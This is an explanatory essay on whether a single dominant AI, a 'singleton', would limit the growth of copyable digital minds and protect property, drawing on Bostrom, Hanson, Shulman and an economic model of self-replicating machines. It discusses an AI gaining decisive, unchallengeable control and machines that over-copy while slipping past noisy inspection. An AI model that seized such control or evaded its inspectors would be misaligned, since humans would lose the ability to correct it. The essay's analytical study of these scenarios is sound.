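# Would a Single Dominant AI Stabilise Population and Enforce Property Rights?

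## What a singleton is, and why minds that can be copied would revive Malthus's problem

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands above all others. The idea belongs to the study of humanity's long-run future, and an AI far more capable than any rival might become such an agency. Some writers hope that a dominant AI would keep the peace, stop ruinous competition and protect property throughout the world, as a competent state does within its borders. Others doubt that it would last or have any reason to do these things. Much of the disagreement concerns an old problem in economics, the tendency of population to grow until it has used up every gain in output. That problem looks solved today, but it may return once computers can copy minds.

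### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe an agency with two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within range. A large enough universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers exist and none can control the rest.

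The definition allows the agency to take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart, and an "upload" (a human mind transferred to a computer) that enhances itself and takes over. He also counted a moral code. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, and they can easily spot cheats, then once enough people keep it, the rest do better by joining, and it spreads until everybody keeps it. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole society, the result is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even with nobody in charge.

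Bostrom stressed that a singleton need not be monolithic. Like a liberal democracy, it could contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own goals. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be so unobtrusive that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. He warned against assuming that a singleton would resemble a giant human bureaucracy, rigid and meddling, though some would. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. Limiting the growth of a population of copyable minds may well be such a problem.

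Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not. He cited a historical trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and, recently, international bodies. If that trend continues, it will end in a single unit. He also thought that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder singletons that rely on central control. A single group with a decisive technological lead could also stop the others from catching up.

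The historical trend is weaker evidence than it seems. The world still has some two hundred states, several of them with nuclear weapons, so it is far from having one agency that nobody can challenge, and a trend towards larger units could stop at a handful of them. An AI would most plausibly become a singleton through a decisive lead, which does not depend on the trend. The hypothesis sets no date and leaves open whether the singleton would be good, and much of the resistance to the idea starts from that second uncertainty.

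### Property, and three questions that are easy to run together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) divides an owner's usual title into four parts: a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession of it, a power to let others in, and a power to transfer the title. The economist Armen Alchian, writing for Econlib, gives a similar list that includes the right to any income from the thing. On both accounts, someone other than the owner enforces the right. A factory owner whose workers occupy the building can call the police; she does not have to fight the workers herself or pay for the eviction. Alchian says this enforcement combines government force and social ostracism.

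*Economic Property Rights* distinguishes a person's actual control of property from their legal title and from any moral claim to it. These can differ, as when somebody holds a valid deed to land that a stronger neighbour farms. In a world with one dominant AI, only the AI could permanently end such a mismatch, and it could also create one wherever it liked. Whether human property would be secure under a singleton therefore depends largely on what the singleton would do.

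Whether a dominant AI would stabilise population and enforce property rights depends on its power, its motives and how long those motives last. It would need the power to stop minds from multiplying until everyone lives at subsistence. The definition of a singleton comes close to guaranteeing this, since an agency with effective control of its domain could limit copying if it chose, at least while it remained a singleton. But an AI able to protect every deed on Earth may have no reason to do so, and the same ability would make expropriation (taking an owner's property without consent or adequate payment) easy. A reason to protect humans while they are useful to the AI may also lapse once they are not, and fifty years of protection would do little about a pressure that can act for millennia. Each of these points needs separate support, because even a proof that only a singleton could restrain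 population would not be evidence that it would be motivated to do so.

### How population growth eats income

Thomas Robert Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8), while subsistence grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4) (passage reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook). *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) restates his conditional argument: if resources grow linearly and population exponentially, population soon approaches the limit of resources, and the resulting poverty checks its growth.

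When income rises above subsistence, more children survive. More workers then share the same land, each produces less, and income falls. When income falls below subsistence, deaths outnumber births, the population shrinks, and the survivors' income recovers. The population settles at the Malthusian equilibrium, where average income is just enough for it to replace itself.

Economic historians write this as a short set of equations, which *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* sets out for a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870. Without the random shocks, they are:

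- $w_t=\alpha_t-\beta p_t$, where $w$ is the logarithm of the real wage, $p$ the logarithm of population, $\alpha$ the level of technology, and $\beta$ the strength with which a larger population lowers the wage;
- $b_t=c_1+\gamma w_t$, the birth rate, which rises with the wage;
- $d_t=c_2-\delta w_t$, the death rate, which falls with it;
- $p_t=p_{t-1}+b_{t-1}-d_{t-1}$, which carries the population forward.

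When births equal deaths, the wage is $(c_2-c_1)/(\gamma+\delta)$, which does not depend on technology. A better plough raises the wage for a while, but the population then grows until the wage falls back to its old level.

Continual improvement raises wages more lastingly than a single invention. If $\alpha$ rises by $g$ every year, the logarithm of the wage settles above its old level by $g/(\beta(\gamma+\delta))$, because the population stays a fixed distance behind the improvements. For illustration, if $g$ is 1% a year, $\beta$ is one half and the combined response $\gamma+\delta$ is 0.02, people live on about 2.7 times subsistence. If the response is a hundred times stronger, they live on 1% more than subsistence. Comfort in this model comes from fast growth combined with slow breeding, so it disappears if breeding speeds up enough and growth does not.

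Bostrom (2004) put the condition more simply in *The Future of Human Evolution*: average income can rise only if the economy grows faster than the population. If output grows at 3% a year and population at 1%, the average person gets about 2% richer each year. If the rates are reversed, the average person gets about 2% poorer. For the last two centuries, the economy has grown faster than the population. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), the economist Robin Hanson put median world income at roughly five times subsistence and rising, but predicted that it must eventually fall.

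### Two brakes, and what copying does to them

Bostrom explained the favourable balance by two facts about human reproduction. The first is that people want far fewer children than they could have. A man who wanted to maximise his offspring would donate to sperm banks as often as they allowed, and hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would provide for any more they had. Bostrom argued that human desires evolved for other conditions and do not maximise offspring in modern ones. The second is that humans reproduce slowly. A couple can produce about one child a year, and a child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

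Reluctance to have children might fade even if nobody ever copied a mind. Genes or upbringing that lead people to have large families become more common with each generation that passes them on. Bostrom cited the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. Such a group would grow more than a thousandfold in five generations if the children stayed and had equally large families, though that is a big assumption. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought this kind of selection was too slow to catch up with an accelerating economy, at least until artificial wombs arrive or growth runs short of raw materials or new knowledge.

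A digital mind, meaning an AI or upload that runs on a computer, has no such biological limit. Copying one is almost instantaneous, and a copy of a trained adult is already a trained adult. Bostrom thought the population of uploads could double in days or less. Hardware still limits growth, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this limit is loose at first, because factories can keep making computers as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for them. Population changes that would take humans several centuries would then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

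Only a few minds need to want to multiply. Hanson gives the example of an upload who is a contract lawyer. She has no particular wish for company, but she will agree to be copied if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. While lawyers' wages are above her minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body, repay the loan and still be glad to exist. So the copying continues until wages fall to that minimum. Lawyers who find copying repugnant must still compete with thousands of her. Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many willing copiers to conspire to keep wages up. A single mind whose lineage doubles every year would have more than ten billion descendants within 34 years.

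Hanson doubts that minds would stop copying when life became poor enough, the way human couples put off children they cannot afford. The minds that multiply are the ones willing to work for least, and lenders would seek them out. He grants that values could end the expansion before scarcity does, if almost no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going wage. Even if copying continued, he does not expect utter destitution, because lineages that copied wildly for the sake of it would lose out to lineages that invested. The minds that remain would be productive and very frugal, with few pleasures that did not earn back their cost.

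Under this pressure, wages fall towards the running cost of a digital mind, which may be far below the cost of food and shelter. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the human would need 120 times as much energy. Nobody knows the real ratio. But if humans cost more to keep than digital minds do, wages could fall low enough that humans who own nothing starve while digital minds can still replace themselves.

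The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees about wages. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his view that smart machines will always complement human workers and never simply replace them, so people who work well with the machines, and those who serve the newly rich, will earn a good deal. This describes most automation so far fairly well, but it is harder to believe of a machine that can do everything a human can. As the post points out, it is difficult to imagine an employer paying the human more than the machine costs to run. Even if Cowen is right about humans, the digital minds would still compete with their own copies.

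### The arithmetic of doubling

To see whether a big enough universe could solve the problem, suppose a population of 10 billion minds, somewhat more than the number of people alive now, grows to $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growing by that factor of $10^{70}$ takes $\log_2 10^{70}=70/\log_{10}2$, or about 233, doublings.

At one doubling a year, that takes 233 years, and at one doubling a day it takes 233 days. Even at 1% growth a year, it takes about 16,200 years ($\ln 10^{70}/\ln 1.01$), only a few times as long as writing has existed. At 0.1%, it takes about 161,000 years. A mind presumably needs more than one atom to run on, so growth would have to stop long before any of these times. The calculation shows only that steady growth must end, whatever its rate, and not when it would end or whether restraint or hunger would end it.

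Economic growth faces the same limit. In the passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson says that current growth rates cannot continue for ten thousand more years. At 2% a year, output over that period would multiply by about $10^{86}$, or a million times today's world output for every atom in the observable universe. At some point, then, the economy must grow more slowly than a population can, even a population of ordinary humans reproducing biologically, and copying minds brings that point closer.

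Settling space postpones Malthus's problem. Nothing travels faster than light, so $t$ years after the expansion begins, the settled region is at most a sphere with volume $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi c^3t^3$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Even at this maximum, new territory is added only at the sphere's surface, so the rate of addition is proportional to $t^2$, as Bostrom says. The total volume then grows at a rate of $3/t$ a year, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000. A population that grows exponentially keeps the same percentage growth rate, so it eventually outgrows the settled region, however low that rate is.

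In the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*, one reader suggested that settlers could stay ahead of the Malthusian trap by spreading out faster than they multiplied, and another replied that exponential growth always outruns polynomial growth in the end. How long expansion helps depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, starting with a sphere one light-year in radius at the end of year one, and resources are evenly distributed through space. If the population grows at 1% a year, resources per head rise for three centuries, to more than a million times their starting level, and don't fall back to that level until about year 2,340. If the population doubles every year, resources per head peak in year four at about eight times the starting level and are below it by year twelve. Expanding into space would therefore delay the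 trap for a long time if the population grew slowly, but only briefly if minds copied themselves freely.

### Why a guaranteed income would go bankrupt

Bostrom thought that a programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income, while permitting unlimited reproduction, would go bankrupt very quickly even with stellar economic growth. Suppose the economy doubles every year, far faster than any on record, while the number of recipients doubles every month, and the programme initially costs 1% of output. Each month its cost doubles while output rises by about 6%, so during the eighth month the cost exceeds the economy's entire output. Smaller payments would only delay this. A programme that started at one millionth of output would still fail before the end of the second year.

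The payment also encourages copying, because every copy receives an income and its maker no longer has to find a way for it to earn one. Anyone who wants more minds of their own sort can have them at public expense. Shulman and Bostrom describe the resulting claims on transfer payments as "effectively insatiable". Human welfare states make a similar promise to support however many children people have, which has been affordable because people have few children and have them slowly.

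*Superintelligence 17*, in its summary of Bostrom's book, says that the population is likely to grow until resources constrain it if newcomers draw on a common pool, but that this is avoidable if their parents provide for them. The first claim seems right, but the second seems a little optimistic. Making parents pay doesn't stop a lineage of eager copiers from dividing its own fortune into smaller and smaller shares. It also doesn't keep wages up, because the copies of Hanson's lawyer pay for themselves out of what they earn. It does keep the cost from falling on everyone else, so a mind that declines to copy itself keeps what it has.

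Hanson was fairly optimistic about such people. Total wealth should rise while wages fall, so someone with diversified assets could stop working and still get richer, and an upload who resisted copying could become effectively immortal. But all of this depends on ownership, and a human with shares but no saleable labour, surrounded by an immense number of digital minds living near subsistence, keeps her shares only if someone enforces her title to them. Someone must also enforce the rule that whoever makes a copy pays for it, and enforce it everywhere a copier could go.

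## The case that only a singleton could hold competition in check

Hanson's frugal workers would be poor, but they would still be people of a sort, with lives they preferred to having none. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom raised a worse possibility. Competition might go on to change the minds themselves, until they had no experiences at all or none worth having. He argued that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, in roughly the following steps:

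1. Left alone, competition may favour agents that have given up consciousness or the activities that make life worth living.
2. Nobody can stop such agents from ever arising.
3. Agents that keep consciousness and those activities, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, will therefore hold their place only if someone changes the fitness function (the rule, set by nature and by institutions, that determines which kinds of agent multiply fastest).
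4. A free market would not make that change by itself.
5. A local power that made it would fall behind rivals that did not.
6. A singleton has no rivals to fall behind.

If the first premise describes the default course of events, then a singleton is the only remedy, but Bostrom did not claim that it does. He knew of no strong reason for or against the premise. He mainly wanted to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution will keep moving in a good direction because it has produced ever more intelligent life so far. That record may be due to luck. If life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it began, observers on the remaining planet would still see a long history of progress.

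### Outsourced minds and joyless ones

Bostrom's first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, starts with uploads who copy themselves. Neuroscience advances until engineers can separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts, hire a language module better than her own, and eventually hire an executive module that studies her goals and runs her affairs. Modules built to a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so minds become more alike. An upload who insists on doing her own thinking may enjoy it, but she is less efficient than her competitors, and they gradually displace her.

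At the end of this process, no one conscious may be left. Most people think a corporation has no experiences beyond those of the people in it, and an economy of modules could be like a corporation with the people taken out. It might be very rich and technically brilliant but benefit no one. Bostrom thinks a conscious machine matters as much as a biological human, so he objects to the loss of consciousness rather than to machines replacing humans.

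Minds may not split into separate modules so easily. An arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive, so the most efficient bundle could be something like a whole human mind. Economists similarly argue that firms exist because doing a job in-house is often cheaper than arranging a contract for it each time. Bostrom admits that whole minds could prove most efficient, and claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that they will. Even if the human mind is the best design for neurons that cannot be copied or rewired at will, it may be a poor one when they can be.

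In his other scenario, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious but lose nearly everything they enjoy. People like jokes, music, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Perhaps the fittest future minds will have no such tastes and will spend their whole existence on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

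Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that showing off would preserve play. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and much human art and generosity may work similarly. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly could also certify its abilities using fewer resources than a symphony would take. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

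Hanson objects to condemning one's descendants in advance. *Superintelligence 18*, the next post in the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him advising people to look closely at such lives, from the viewpoint of the typical person living one, before disowning them. Foragers despised farmers, and farmers despised industrial workers. This is a fair reply to the joyless scenario, where the workers might take pride in things that people today fail to appreciate, but it doesn't help with the mindless outsourcers, who have no point of view to consider.

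### Why the remedy has to be the fitness function

The most direct remedy would be to prevent unwanted kinds of agent from ever appearing. Bostrom thought an advanced society could almost eliminate random copying errors. It could compare every copy of an upload with the original before running it, and encrypt the designs of self-replicating machines so that any random change would make them useless. But minds also change by growing up, learning, adding new abilities and combining modules, and nobody could predict all the results. To prevent every unwanted result, a society would have to forbid all experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom thought such an unchanging world undesirable in itself.

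Even if no new kinds of people ever arose, the founding population would already include some who would surely upload if they could, copy themselves as often as possible and give up all leisure to do it. Their descendants would come to dominate. Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population beforehand.

The remaining option is to change the conditions under which agents multiply. Laws and customs already influence who prospers. Policing, for example, makes skill at burglary less valuable. A society could therefore, in principle, set conditions in which eudaemonic agents do well. Bostrom wanted only to stop other agents from crowding them out, not to remake every niche in their favour. Mindless robots that owned property and traded with eudaemonic agents might even leave those agents better off, if the robots increased total resources by enough.

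### Losing ground without losing property

An agent can be outcompeted in two senses. Its rivals may take the resources it lives on, so that it dies out, as often happens to a species. Or it may survive indefinitely while its share of population and wealth shrinks towards zero.

Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and their competitors with 1%, and everyone earns 3% a year. The competitors reinvest all their earnings, while the eudaemonic agents spend a third of theirs on music, friends and philosophy, so their wealth grows at 2%. After $t$ years, the ratio of eudaemonic wealth to competitors' wealth is $99(1.02/1.03)^t$. The eudaemonic share falls to 50% when $t=\ln 99/\ln(1.03/1.02)$, or about 471 years.

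| Year | Eudaemonic share of wealth | Eudaemonic wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 200 | 93% | 52 times |
| 471 | 50% | 11,000 times |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 400 million times |

Nobody in this example steals anything. Strict enforcement of property rights would keep the eudaemonic agents from losing what they own, which prevents the first kind of defeat but not the second, because it would also protect their competitors' gains.

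Whether the second kind is bad depends on what one cares about. Bostrom called it a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents were perfectly safe, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. Someone who cares mainly about her own life and her friends' lives has little to complain of in year 1,000, but she should worry if wealth can buy weapons or legislation. Bostrom doubted that the eudaemonic agents could keep their property for ever once competitors surrounded them.

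The outcome also depends heavily on when growth stops. Neither fortune can grow for ever in a finite world, and once agents have claimed everything, strict enforcement preserves the division that exists at that moment. In the example, the eudaemonic agents would keep 93% if growth ended in year 200, but less than 1% if it ended in year 1,000.

A tax could hold the shares steady from the beginning. Taking a third of the competitors' gains, or just under 1% of their wealth each year, would slow their growth from 3% to 2%. If the government gave the revenue to the eudaemonic agents, it could tax less, because the subsidy would speed up their growth. With a eudaemonic share of $s$, the necessary tax is $s/3$ of the competitors' gains. This is 33% at the start, when there are few competitors to tax, and about 17% once the two groups are equally wealthy. A government that waited could set a lower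 rate, but it would preserve a smaller eudaemonic share.

### Why a market would not do this by itself

The case for taxing investment to subsidise enjoyment depends on private spending not being enough to support eudaemonic lives, and Bostrom gave three reasons for thinking it would not be. The policy may seem strange because people who value such a life can spend their own money on it, and no government today thinks it must discourage saving to make sure people have fun.

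Property rights may not be reliably enforced. Powerful agents could seize wealth in a coup, take it in many small thefts, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could rob too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more than they took because they are less productive. He admitted that an open war over resources might not simply set eudaemonic agents against the rest, and that some of them might end up on the winning side. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, these survivors would then be secure. But an alliance that nobody could leave or defeat would itself be a kind of singleton, formed only after a destructive war.

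Values may also drift. Even if property rights are perfectly enforced, an owner or her heirs may come to want something else. If 0.1% of eudaemonic wealth passed each year to agents with other values, and none came back, half would be gone in about 690 years, even if both groups' wealth grew at the same rate. Bostrom suggests that an upload could guard against such drift with a safety pact, for instance by making a trusted copy of herself before a risky self-improvement and giving the copy authority to reverse it. That might help careful individuals, but to prevent the overall loss, the whole eudaemonic population would have to be about as careful for as long as the competition lasted.

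The remaining difficulty is that the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If a million people were each willing to give $100 to ensure that such agents still exist in the far future, and a conservation fund could ensure this for $10 million, each would need to give only $10. But one person's $10 makes almost no difference to the outcome, so each has a reason to keep it and hope that the others pay.

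Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show that a market can also fail without theft. In their model economy, humans own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm has one machine, which is used up in production. The firm chooses how much electricity, $e$, to buy, and the machine produces $f(e)$. The machine's software turns the first $h$ units of this output into new machines with the same software, and any remainder into goods for humans. In the efficient economy $h=1$, so each machine makes one replacement and the rest of its output goes to humans.

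Suppose a small copying error creates a few machines with $h$ slightly above 1. If buyers can read software perfectly, there are prices at which these mutants don't spread. Machines that overproduce themselves sell for nothing, so a firm that has one gains nothing by powering more copies of it. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the mutants get the same electricity as the others and leave more descendants. In the only stable equilibrium, machines then make only more machines, and human consumption is zero.

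The interesting case lies in between, where buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is still unstable, however small the noise. Say the error is never more than $a$, so that a normal machine never gives a reading above $1+a$, and suppose the market is as harsh as possible, scrapping the whole brood whenever a reading is higher than that. A mutant makes $h$ copies and escapes detection with probability $G(1+a-h)$, where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the error. Its line therefore grows each generation by a factor of at least

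$$h\,G(1+a-h).$$

The factor equals 1 when $h=1$, and its slope there is $G(a)-g(a)=1-0=1$, where $g$ is the density of the error. So the factor exceeds 1 for a mutant that overproduces very slightly, because its extra offspring increase in proportion to the deviation, while its chance of being caught increases much more slowly.

For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 and follows a triangular distribution, so large errors are rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading too high for a normal machine 0.5% of the time. Its line still grows by about 0.5% a generation, and would go from one machine in a million to matching the number of normal machines in about 2,800 generations.

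Property rights in this economy are secure from beginning to end. At the end, the humans still own all the firms and all the electricity, but machines and electricity sell for nothing and there is no food. The model is therefore a useful warning against equating the enforcement of property rights with human prosperity.

However, the proof depends on the density of the error falling smoothly to zero at its limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1.01 copies would be caught 5% of the time, and scrapping its copies would be enough to make the line die out. Humans in the model can cut a machine's power but cannot correct its software, whereas Bostrom expected an advanced society to be able to check every copy against the original. The model also has no government, so it cannot show that a singleton would do better. A singleton that relied on the same noisy readings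 would miss the same mutants, so it would need better inspection than the market has or some limit on the total number of machines.

### The race for unowned space

Nobody yet has property rights over most of the universe, so enforcing existing rights would leave most of it open to whoever arrived first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race to settle it. He wanted to predict what a region of space would look like after aliens colonised it, but the model would apply equally to humanity's descendants.

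In the model, "seeds" travel between "oases", which are places with resources worth using, such as stars. A seed lands and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first seed to land there owns it. The colonists have varied or changeable values and enough independence to act on them. Hanson also assumes that the process started from a single origin and has gone on long enough for selection to determine what happens at the front.

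If a colony launches $N$ seeds, and $A$ seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, it has on average $N/A$ successful offspring. Let $x$ be the distance from one oasis to the next and $T$ the time between one landing and the next. The leading edge then belongs to the colonists who

$$\text{maximise } \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{N}{A}\ge 1.$$

For example, suppose colonies at the front wait until they can launch 1,000 seeds. One seed in 100 survives, so each colony has ten offspring. A more impatient lineage leaves as soon as it can launch 200 seeds. Each of its colonies has only two offspring, but they get ahead and their descendants form the front until a still more impatient lineage overtakes them. The pressure to leave earlier stops only when each colony has on average one surviving offspring, because any faster lineage would die out. Nearly all the growth at the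 oases then goes to replacing seeds that perish on the way.

Selection at the front therefore favours colonists who care about staying there. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up rather than settling down to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling in a forest and leaves charcoal behind.

Bostrom lists a race to colonise space among the problems that a singleton could solve, and says Hanson's model predicts that without a singleton the race would burn up the cosmic commons. That is a little stronger than the model's prediction, in which the race would waste a good deal but might leave a lot for later settlers. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light, and Hanson suggests that slower waves of settlers might come through later and use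 them. A wave travelling at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations in which to act. In its own model, settlers travel very long distances in few generations, so they might keep the values they set out with. Hanson left coordination among colonies out of the 1998 model. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the behaviour of humanity's descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they don't coordinate, the race is the expected outcome. A singleton is the most complete form of coordination, though perhaps not the only one.

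### Why a local power falls behind

A country acting alone could protect its eudaemonic agents by taxing the fast growers as described above, which would keep the shares of wealth within its borders constant forever. But its own share of the world's wealth would shrink if other countries grew faster. If the policy held its growth to 2% a year while a neighbour without the policy grew at 3%, the country could start with 99% of the world's wealth and have less than half after 471 years. Bostrom describes this as selection reappearing at a higher level.

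The wait could be much shorter when minds can copy themselves. If the neighbour gained one doubling a month on the careful country, the careful country's share would fall from 99% to less than half in under seven months. Bostrom thought governments might also see this coming and cut back their eudaemonic policies at once, well before any rival overtook them.

This step of the argument depends on how closely power follows growth. A small country that can defend itself cheaply, or has reliable allies, may survive for a long time beside a much richer neighbour. It would then lose only in Bostrom's second sense, because its share of the world would shrink while life at home went on undisturbed. His claim that such powers would become marginal is therefore more secure than his claim that they would become extinct or have to give up.

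A singleton has no outside rival that could outgrow it, so it can accept slower growth for as long as it likes, provided that it also keeps challengers from arising inside. It could therefore protect eudaemonic agents without being overtaken, but it could equally well pursue something else if it preferred.

Bostrom's earlier note on singletons lists what limits the harm a badly run state can do: other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and better-run countries give its reformers an example to follow. He acknowledges that none of these checks would work on a bad singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it as a safeguard. Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if one group tried to impose it by force on others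 with significant power.

### What a singleton could do about population

A singleton that wanted to protect eudaemonic agents could do so in several ways. The crudest is to ban the unwanted way of life, such as outsourcing one's mind. Bostrom thought this would waste resources, because outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for eudaemonic minds, would allow outsourcing to continue where it was most valuable. He would reserve outright bans for the most dangerous types of agent, such as those designed to be hostile to humans.

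Taxes of this kind affect which minds prosper, but they may not stop the number of minds from growing until everyone is poor. A singleton would have to limit copying to prevent that. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think society would soon restrict the practice. It might issue a fixed number of permits to reproduce, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs.

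Permits can keep the population from outgrowing the economy, but they do not control which kinds of minds make it up. If the singleton sold the permits, minds eager to copy themselves would presumably outbid everyone else, and the population would be comfortable on average but less and less eudaemonic. The singleton would therefore need separate policies for the population's size and its makeup, or at least a rule about who gets the permits.

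A bond works by setting a minimum on each mind's wealth. If a mind costs $c$ a year to run and safe investments return $r$, an endowment of $c/r$ will support it indefinitely. That is 20 years' running costs if $r$ is 5%, and 100 years' if $r$ is 1%. A lineage with total wealth $W$ can have at most $Wr/c$ members, so it can't keep dividing its fortune into ever smaller shares. Wages might still fall below the cost of living, but an endowed mind would not depend on them. Creditors must be unable to seize the endowment, though, or a copy could borrow it and be destitute as soon as the loan came due. If returns fell over time, as they probably would in an economy running short of new resources, earlier bonds would be too small.

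Copying also threatens elections, since a candidate could win by manufacturing voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share her voting power with them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* went further and proposed treating each lineage as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes. Each unit would also receive one basic income however many members it had, so a unit that copied too freely would impoverish only itself.

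Other participants found two problems with this proposal. The first was that copies diverge, and a copy that has lived its own life for years looks like a separate person with a right to leave. If every such copy could leave and claim its own income and votes, the limit on copying would disappear, so the proposer suggested a yearly quota of departures tied to economic growth. The second, harder problem was that efficient units could attack inefficient ones by force, hacking or political manoeuvre. The proposer had assumed a monopoly of power that would prevent this, and another participant replied that such a monopoly reintroduces the singleton.

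Enforcing any of these limits would require somebody to know what was happening inside computers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that society would have to be able to govern any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned machines. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and then lose its memory of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check it. They add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide than they are now, and one hidden computer could hold a great many illegal copies.

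Controlling reproduction raises a moral objection, since few people today would accept permits for human children. Shulman and Bostrom respond by asking whether the rule would be acceptable for humans if they could copy themselves just as easily. If it would, applying it to digital minds does not discriminate against machines. They also argue that regulation would protect the new minds. Human parents usually love their children, but a firm that makes a million workers may have no such feelings, and without rules it could create minds whose lives were not worth living.

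Finally, a singleton could decide who gets unowned space. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the overwhelming majority of resources lie beyond Earth, even counting only the solar system, so present borders and titles cover very little of what could be owned. A society with access to those resources could grow until it dwarfed the others and could then easily coerce them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend supplementing the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars states from claiming territory in space, to reduce the risk of conflict. A singleton could instead allot regions in advance, which would remove the incentive to get there first. It would have to act before the race was well under way, because seeds travelling at close to the speed of light would be very hard to call back.

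## The case for doing without a singleton

A singleton that could limit copying and divide up the stars could do almost anything else it wanted, so it matters how bad the alternative would be and whether anything short of a singleton could improve it. Hanson, who predicted the fall to subsistence, thinks life at subsistence might be quite good.

### A poor world that may be worth living in

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, which he calls ems, short for emulations. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, about 1,000 human originals supply all the copies, which form competing clans of perhaps billions or trillions, and the economy doubles at least once a month. In a comment under Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), someone who seems to be Hanson guesses that a typical em would live about 10% above subsistence. Slate Star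 Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall.

Subsistence would mean something different for an em than for people in Malthus's world, where a population at subsistence contains a good deal of hunger and disease. An em at subsistence can pay for its computer, energy and cooling, which doesn't imply that it feels hungry. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), quotes Hanson's claim that poor ems need not suffer exhaustion, pain, sickness or sudden death either. Automation would make most of their jobs at least modestly challenging, and they could have excellent entertainment and a long, comfortable retirement. Poverty would carry little shame because nearly all ems would be poor.

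Hanson adds that almost every animal, and almost every human until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that hearing this would not make any middle-class parent feel better about a child's poverty. Caplan is surely right, but Hanson's account of what em lives would be like doesn't depend on this comparison.

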